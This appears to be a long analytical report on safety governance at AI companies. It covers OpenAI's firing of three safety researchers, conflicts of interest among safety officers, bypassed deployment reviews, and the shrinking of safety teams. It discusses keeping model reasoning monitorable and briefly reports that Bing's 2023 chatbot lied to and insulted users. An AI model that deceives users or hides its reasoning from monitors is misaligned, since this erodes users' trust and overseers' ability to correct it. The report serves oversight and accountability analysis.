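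Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause can't stop the signer from raising those concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Allowing disclosure is valuable because people can't criticize a clause they don't know about.

### The dismissals of October 2026

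OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on safety and alignment. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, urging companies to preserve "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed designs for models that would reason for longer but write less of their reasoning down. Balesni posted a link on OpenAI's Slack to a proposal against such designs by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Balesni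 and colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt, he gave him a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and he and Korbak messaged each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

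On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

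#### Reasons given

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

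All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

On 8 October the fired OpenAI safety researchers published a letter to the company's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with outside organizations, so that nobody "has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers said they had coordinated their own outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute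 their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns, and agreed with the letter that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

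#### Developments since 9 October

OpenAI later described a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the sole reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

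Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked for a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported a reply deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers.

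One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements with the company on 16 November.

#### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI and the researchers could both be telling the truth about the rules. The Raising Concerns Policy counts unauthorized use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct, separately from leaking, so someone could break a written policy by using Signal without passing on any secret. That would support OpenAI's claim about clear policies, at least for Korbak and Balesni, but it wouldn't show whether the company would have fired anyone else for the same thing. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If other employees used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, his suspicion that OpenAI fired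 him for his safety advocacy becomes much more plausible.

OpenAI has an interest in protecting its model designs, and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal. Those are reasons to withhold information from the public, but they don't explain why the company would give the researchers themselves nothing in writing. In April 2024 it had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless document with three outsiders, and he blamed his dismissal on his raising security concerns with the board.

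The researchers would probably struggle to claim legal protection for their outside contacts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company. He knows of no law covering disclosures to private safety organizations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The researchers' internal advocacy gives them a stronger claim, but an argument about how to design future models may not reveal a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. None of the three appears to have sued.

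The Safety and Security Committee could do more than a court to settle the matter quickly. It could hire an independent lawyer to read the investigation file, ask how OpenAI treated other Signal users, and publish a one-page conclusion without exposing design secrets. The committee was one of the letter's addressees but doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

Whatever the motive, the firings have made OpenAI's channels harder to trust. The policy invites staff to report misconduct to, among other places, Global Security Investigations, the team that interviewed the researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but it would be surprising if none of them were.

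Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell the new assessors what is going on. The terms of the November agreements may not reassure them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reported that Apollo Research, one of the four, cannot publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Anthropic has given its staff a simpler rule, which is to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

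### How to tell whether a channel works

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many reports it receives, how many it substantiates or how long it takes to handle them. The counts would help but are easy to misread, because a company that receives no reports in a year may have had no breaches or may have employees who don't trust the channel.

The best evidence comes from a known failure, the Hugging Face attack. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this account from the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter hadn't mentioned the warnings. If the account is accurate, the employees noticed the right danger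 and told people with the power to act, who decided against them. An anonymous hotline would have added little unless it took the warning to someone with different priorities, such as the Safety and Security Committee.

Companies could apply the same method to lesser breaches. Suppose an outside auditor examines a year of records and finds ten breaches of the framework, four of which employees had already reported through the internal channel. Employees then probably report about 40% of breaches. If they reported twelve that year, the total is around thirty (12 ÷ 0.4). This estimate assumes that auditors and employees find breaches independently, but both will tend to notice the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher. Anthropic could ask the firm that does its annual compliance review to make this comparison. When Anthropic disclosed its four shortfalls in 2024, it didn't mention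 whether any employee had reported them.

A company can also test its channel directly. With the board's knowledge, an auditor could file a fake report of a skipped test and time how long it takes to reach a director. Anonymous surveys could ask staff whether they know where to report and whether they would expect to suffer for it. If OpenAI asked its safety teams these questions before October, it could compare their answers from before and after that month.

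From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymized totals of the disclosures covered employees have made to the state. It won't count disclosures made only inside a company. The attorney general can subpoena those, but the state alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company has answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Many disclosures to the state and few inside a company would suggest that its employees had stopped trusting the internal channel.

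## Independence and conflicts of interest

Staff are more likely to trust a reporting channel if the person who receives the report has nothing to lose by acting on it. The same is true of anyone who makes or checks a determination. Companies often call such people independent, but someone can be independent in some ways and not others. For example, a trustee who owns no shares may still rely on the company she oversees for all her information about its models.

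An outsider can check seven things:

- who appoints the person or body, and who can remove them
- to whom they report
- whether they hold equity, and how the company pays them
- what other jobs they have
- what evidence they can see
- who controls their staff and budget
- whether they can publish a disagreement

In the table, "not public" means the company doesn't appear to have published a current answer. The entries for the officer's shares and other duties describe Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024 and may no longer hold it. The last column describes Google DeepMind's arrangements in 2025.

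| | RSO (Anthropic) | SAG (OpenAI) | SSC (OpenAI Foundation) | LTBT (Anthropic) | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Not public | The chief executive or a delegate, for one-year terms | The Foundation's board | The founders helped choose the first trustees; trustees elect their successors | Not public |
| Reports to | Not public | The chief executive or a delegate | The Foundation's board | Nobody at Anthropic | Not public |
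| Equity and pay | About 242 million shares; pay not public | Not public | Not public | No equity or share of profits | Not public |
| Other duties | Chief science officer | Members are OpenAI leaders | Part-time directors with outside careers | Part-time trustees with outside careers | The known leaders were senior company figures |
| Evidence | The full Risk Report and internal criticism of it | Staff reports, plus further tests it requests | Can demand reports from leadership | Regular briefings and Risk Reports; can request an outside review | Response plans and safety cases |
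| Staff and budget | No budget of his own in the policy | Leadership decides | Can draw on the business's staff through the Foundation; own staff not public | Not public | Not public |
| Public dissent | No published right | No published right | No published right | Can request a public outside review, but has no published right to issue its own | Not public |

The power to remove people probably matters most, because whoever holds it can quickly end someone's access, budget and influence. OpenAI's advisory group has the least protection from removal. OpenAI's committee is much better protected because the chief executive can't dismiss its members, but it depends on the business for most of its information.

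In August 2026, OpenAI said it was increasing the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The increase is welcome, but the leaders who granted it can reverse it. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that an earlier OpenAI safety team never received the computing power it was promised.

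None of the five has a published right to disagree in public, which would be easy to fix. For example, the advisory group at Heron's developer could be allowed to add one paragraph to the system card whenever the chief executive rejected its advice. Before launching on Tuesday, he would know that customers could read that his advisers had wanted two more months. If the disagreement would reveal a weakness to attackers, the company could publish it after engineers repaired the filter.

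### Judging models they helped build

Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, had to judge models that came out of research he helped lead. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was in a similar position as the leader of one of its councils.

A builder's bias needn't always favour release. A scientist proud of a model may be quick to believe that it has reached a capability threshold. He will probably find it harder to believe that the model deceives its users or that his team's safeguards don't work, because either would mean the work had failed. So a builder's judgment deserves more trust on capabilities than on safeguards.

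Automated research complicates this, because Anthropic's business depends on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, the core of the business plan, and as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, the officer has to decide how dangerous recursive self-improvement would be after the company has told investors it needs it.

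Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading. Lawyers may have wanted the finding in the prospectus, since a company can be sued for leaving out something important. A less likely explanation is that the company used the finding as advertising, because it implies very fast progress. Either way, the listing may have affected when the public learned of a safety determination.

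Anthropic bars people from serving as outside reviewers of its Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company or close relatives working there. This rule would exclude both Kaplan and Dario Amodei, whose sister is the company's president.

### Equity and the November listing

As of 30 September 2026, Kaplan held about 242 million Class A shares, including some stock options, and his predecessor Sam McCandlish held about 243 million, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of Kaplan's holding by about $242 million. The Standard reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. At that valuation, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $15 billion in total.

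The founders may not keep most of this money. According to an AI-generated summary attached to the Straits Times article, Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. If Kaplan does so, his own share of each dollar's movement falls to about $48 million. Such a pledge makes greed a less plausible motive, but someone who plans to fund good causes with his shares also has a reason to want them to rise.

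Employees are in a similar position on a smaller scale, since many of those who read the full Risk Report presumably own stock. Before the listing, the share price changed only when the company raised money or arranged a sale, so few people could have estimated how much delaying a model affected the company's value. Now anyone can look up how the market reacted. The next report after August's is due by February 2027 and will probably be the first that Anthropic's executives approve while their shares trade daily.

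Equity can also encourage caution, because a disaster could ruin the company. But a share can't fall below zero, however much harm other people suffer, and a holder who sells early may escape even that loss. Anthropic could reduce the problem by paying its officer a fixed salary and making him keep any shares for several years after he leaves the post, so that he could still lose money from a bad approval. Appointing an officer who isn't a founder would reduce it more.

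OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what equity its advisory group's members hold. Its 2024 dispute with former staff showed that equity can also discourage people from speaking out if the company can threaten to take it back.

### Altman's committee seat and the two boards

In May 2024, OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make safety recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). CEO Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it. Obsolete reports that the other five original members were senior staff, including the heads of security and Preparedness and the chief scientist. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company whose safety practices they were examining, and five of those six ultimately reported to Altman.

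It made sense for staff to sit on the committee, since they knew how the models worked. But an employee who thought Altman, the chief executive, was launching models too quickly would have had to argue this in front of him. The committee's recommendations then went to a board on which Altman also sat. By September he had left the committee and Zico Kolter had become its chair. OpenAI declined to comment on why Altman left.

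Removing him solved the most obvious problem. A less obvious one is the overlap between the Foundation's board and the business's. Kolter and Paul Christiano have no vote on the business's board, but the committee's other members probably do. Those members may approve an ambitious sales plan and later have to consider halting the model it depends on. The agreement with California requires them to put the mission ahead of stockholders on safety questions, but having approved the plan may still influence them.

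One advantage of overlapping boards is that a director who sees the business's launch schedule can ask about a model before it's ready. As observers, Kolter and Christiano get some of this benefit without voting on commercial plans. Giving every committee member the same status would make sense, though the Foundation might then need more directors.

Christiano has a different kind of conflict because he is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This keeps an OpenAI overseer from judging competitors' models, but the government loses one of its best-qualified evaluators for this work. Before 2021, he did foundational work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a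 method of training models on people's judgments. He also has ties to a competitor as a former Anthropic trustee.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement auditors call the three lines of defence. The teams that build and sell a product manage its risks from day to day. A separate risk function sets limits and challenges those teams. Internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of to management.

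Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, recommended the three lines of defense model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He expected it to reveal risks that nobody was covering and to help directors oversee management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he argued that internal auditors could identify ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He conceded that audits add friction, that management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practices.

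An auditor at Heron's developer would ask for the record of the evaluator's suspicion that test questions had leaked, then find out who had read it and why they had accepted or dismissed the concern. If there was no record, she would tell the board committee. She wouldn't need to decide whether 74% was a fair score, so the work would take persistence more than expertise in biology.

OpenAI has something like the first two groups. Research and product teams take the risks, and the Safety Advisory Group challenges them, although it advises the same leadership that wants to ship the product. Its Frontier Governance Framework promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure that risk management follows the rules. Lawyers and compliance staff usually answer to management, so these reviews aren't internal audit unless the reviewers report to directors. For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight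 to the board of its Irish subsidiary, whose members the parent company presumably chooses.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer implements the policy, approves risk assessments and receives complaints, so the role spans all three groups. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for an Executive Risk Council, but it was to oversee security programmes and have executives as sponsors. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews but does not assign them to anyone. The closest thing to an audit is the yearly outside check, which Anthropic limits to procedure.

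Schuett's proposal would therefore add something at both companies. An audit team reporting to OpenAI's safety committee would also give the committee's part-time members their own staff to examine the business.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, including governance and accountability, based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received an overall C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies each received a D or lower.

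Those grades are a rough guide to independence at best. They combine governance with topics such as current harms and information sharing, and a company that publishes a weak rule may score higher than one that keeps a strong rule private. The institute also chooses the panel and the indicators. Its ranking of the top three companies is still plausible on governance, since Google DeepMind's column in the table has the most gaps.

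*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) tests "affordance analysis", a method that looks at what a document demands, encourages or merely allows. The conclusion in its title sounds too strong, because the framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at the High level. But OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, and if those leaders have a commercial reason to find the safeguards sufficient, the requirement guarantees much less than its wording suggests.

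### The case for closeness

People who work closely with a model know things that an independent reviewer doesn't, and colleagues may listen to them sooner. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made this argument in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under an executive who also oversees research. He called the merger vital because it would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launches, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

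The argument that insiders know more is partly right. In 2024 Anthropic's staff discovered that their tests lacked basic techniques, a flaw that an outsider reading the results would probably have missed. But METR's reviewers, who didn't build Anthropic's models, judged from private data that some of the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met, though not for any particular model. Access seems to have given the reviewers much of what they needed, but they had that access only because Anthropic cooperated.

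The evidence on influence is weaker. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack were insiders who understood the problem, and the executives still overruled them. OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the merger, and Saachi Jain, who had taken over as head of safety systems in the reorganization, explained the decision to the public. That fits Chen's prediction, but OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after a break-in, so the merger may have had little to do with the decision.

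A reviewer has to notice a flaw and then insist that somebody fix it. If, hypothetically, an insider notices 80% of serious flaws but insists on fixing only half of those when colleagues object, the insider raises 40% of the flaws. An outsider who notices 50% and insists on fixing 90% of those raises 45%. If they work separately, at least one of them raises about 67% (1 − 0.6 × 0.55). This example shows why noticing more flaws doesn't by itself make someone the better reviewer, and why a company shouldn't have to choose between the two.

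OpenAI could keep its safety engineers inside the research teams and still bar anyone who worked on a model or its safeguards from chairing the advisory group's review of that model. It could also test Chen's claim by publishing how often safety staff asked for changes before each launch and how often they got them.

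## Episodes of bypass, reversal and reorganization

Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), and they ran into the problem that reviewers can do nothing about a model nobody submits to them. Microsoft wrote in a policy document that the two companies had worked out the board's processes in 2021 and had defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in further products. They had put GPT-4, among other models, through the process.

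Press accounts describe the DSB as giving or withholding approval. The companies don't appear to have published its rules, so it is unclear what was supposed to happen if one of them went ahead without approval.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft tried an early version on Bing users in India, reportedly without the DSB's approval. The fullest account is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes its passage on how OpenAI's board found out. Tasha McCauley, then a director, was leaving a meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

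Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, puts more of the blame on Microsoft. According to its summary of the reporting, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded anyway, without telling OpenAI's leadership at the time. That would excuse Altman if he still didn't know when he briefed the board. But the New Yorker wrote that he "neglected to mention" the test, which implies that he knew about it.

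Microsoft's account has changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Its spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company has since confirmed that they did, according to Madhyamam. There is now little doubt that the test took place, but the claim that it lacked approval depends on the accounts of people who were at OpenAI, since neither company appears to have released the DSB's records. Neither company appears to have announced any consequences.

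techyes summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, and within days users found that it could insult them, lie to them and sulk. Microsoft quickly restricted it and spent months improving it. Because the warning was not a DSB decision, Microsoft broke no known rule by ignoring it.

A joint board can work only if both partners refuse to run a model until the board approves it. They could have built that refusal into the software, much as OpenAI's Control Room now requires a model's servers to get authorization before generating a response. Microsoft's engineers could still have removed the check, but they could hardly have done so by accident.

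### What had the safety board approved?

OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them what the DSB had decided. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, he told them the DSB had cleared several releases, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Toner voted to dismiss Altman, so she isn't a neutral witness, but this claim would be unusually easy to check because the approvals should exist in writing.

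Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati said that after Altman told her this, she asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer at the time, and his account didn't match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she made sure the model went through the board anyway. Elon Musk's lawyers played the deposition in May 2026 at the trial of his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI over its change into a for-profit business. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor.

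Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, the Piedmont Exedra reported. By Murati's account, the review did take place, if she was talking about the same model. Molo asked an expert witness on nonprofits to assume his version was true, and the expert said that a board could not accept such conduct. Because he was assuming the facts, his answer doesn't help establish them.

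Murati's testimony deserves some weight because she gave it under oath and also said things that helped Altman, including that she had wanted him to stay in his job. However, she now runs a competing AI company. DW reported that when Molo asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so". KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's corporate form and charitable purpose, so the verdict is not evidence of who was right about the safety review.

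If Murati's account is right, the attempt to skip review failed because she checked with the lawyer who had supposedly given the opinion. The question was whether the review process covered the model, and OpenAI later explained the missing safety report for GPT-4.1 on the same grounds. A company could require its lawyers to put every exemption in writing and send it to the reviewers, so that the process doesn't depend on an executive happening to be suspicious.

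Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 without any communication with directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she has strong reasons to favour his side. Her complaint is also about not being informed, and nothing public suggests that the directors had a right to approve individual products at that time.

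### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Neither the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, nor the Safety Advisory Group had the power to block the launch.

The Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, wrote that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, despite complaints from employees. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

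Many of the critics expected the model to pass, and they were dismayed that OpenAI was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Their complaint was about the process, so it holds even if the model was harmless. Staff who get used to passing tests on a fixed date will find it much harder to move the date when a result is ambiguous.

OpenAI had a reasonable defence. A member of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that one week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

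Other developers should copy the fallback plan. If the company behind Heron, the invented model, had kept an earlier version that scored well below 70%, the chief executive could have launched that version on Tuesday while engineers repaired the filter. But a fallback helps only if someone spots an alarming result before launch. The team had warned the advisory group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, so a subtle problem would have been easy to miss.

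OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future. The member of the Preparedness team said the lesson was "Let's not do it again."

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept that commitment. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions weren't "very fair" and that its safety practices were still rigorous. Obsolete also noted that OpenAI released its web research tool, Deep Research, weeks before publishing the safety report, which described the product as a frontier model. OpenAI could settle much of this by stating in each system card how many days testers had with the final version of the model.

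### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had undisputed legal power to dismiss the chief executive. It voted to do so on 16 November 2023 and announced the decision the next day, making Murati interim chief executive. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, who were reluctant to add details even in private. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit.

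Four days after the announcement, Altman was set to return. Stokel-Walker attributes the reversal to an unprecedented employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

#### What the directors had against him

Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had collected about seventy pages of material, including Slack messages, to show that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, shouldn't be running OpenAI. thezvi writes that Sutskever sent the collection to other directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Murati and Toner had also been documenting Altman's actions. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Even so,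 he changed sides within days of the dismissal.

Toner gave her account publicly in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, and that after years of this the four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She said the situation became critical in October 2023, after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. She claims that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

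Not all of the grievances concerned safety. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said that he didn't benefit from it. Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in the internal documents, which describe many alleged deceptions that might each have been dismissed as minor. This helps explain why the directors found it so hard to justify themselves in 30 minutes. They had to describe a pattern, much of it confidential, to an audience that wanted a specific event.

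Murati had told directors of her doubts about Altman, and in court she described him as "creating chaos". But she also testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive, and that in November 2023 OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone could sincerely believe both that a chief executive misleads his colleagues and that removing him overnight would destroy the company.

#### Trust or safety

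The later review blamed a breakdown in trust and not safety concerns, but some of the directors' distrust was about safety reviews, including the disputed DSB approvals and Altman's silence about India. A director who can't rely on the chief executive's account of what the reviewers approved is much less able to oversee safety, whatever motive she gives for her vote.

OpenAI never released a written report of the review. Altman told the New Yorker that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on it. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", and some board members said the doubts might make another investigation necessary. thezvi calls the inquiry "mostly fake". The public facts don't support a charge that harsh, but OpenAI has made it difficult to rebut by not releasing a written report.

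The directors in 2023 also had no well-tested lesser power to use first, though they could have asked for every DSB approval in writing and told the staff what they found. The committee that now oversees safety decisions can halt a single release, which is much easier to defend to employees.

#### Private agreements

For years, some of OpenAI's formal arrangements had been weaker than they looked. Its charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI would stop competing and assist it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made keeping that clause his top demand during negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor, says Altman agreed, but that he then found a provision allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. He says Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei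 read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if both of them asked him to. All three confirmed the pact to the New Yorker, though Brockman called it informal. The board was alarmed when it found out, because two of the people it was supposed to supervise had apparently gained a say in a decision that belonged to the directors.

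Accounts differ on whether Holden Karnofsky, then a director, voted against OpenAI's first for-profit structure. According to notes from the time, he did, but the minutes recorded an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, which might make a sceptic doubt his version, but notes made at the time are better evidence than memories years later.

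### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

The safety teams that OpenAI broke up in 2024 had no formal say over releases. OpenAI created one of them, the Superalignment team, in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The New Yorker put the potential value of that pledge at more than a billion dollars.

Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that the real figure was one to two per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The team believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

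The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the pledge was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and its total kept growing. If the total had doubled, the pledge would have equaled 10% of it. But the total would have had to grow tenfold for the pledge to equal 2%, and the team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati about the shortage. She reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

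Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded their team, which it had promised resources, and moved some of its members to other groups. Later that month, Bajwa and Sriram of Reuters noted the closure in their report on the company's new Safety and Security Committee, which could make recommendations.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team was closer to an in-house adviser. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years there, and the company absorbed the team into other departments. He wrote that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was prepared for artificial general intelligence. He also cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

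Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024. He told Fortune that the departures hadn't been "a coordinated thing" and that people were individually giving up. This is one critic's count, and it depends on whom he included. His explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the staff shrank by about half without any executive deciding to cut it.

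The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman later attributed the departures to his "vibes", which he told the New Yorker don't fit with much of traditional AI safety. That may be partly right, since researchers can disagree about how to make AI safe and a chief executive doesn't have to agree with any particular school. But it doesn't explain the missing computers.

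### The Preparedness team

The Preparedness team had more influence over releases than the other two, because its tests supplied the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group used. The team also had trouble keeping a leader.

| Head of Preparedness | When he left the post | Next role | How the news came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | July 2024 | Work on AI reasoning | A press report |
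| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About March 2025 | Intern on a healthcare team | His own LinkedIn post, weeks later |
| Dylan Scandinaro | By August 2026 | Not public | Press reports about the team |

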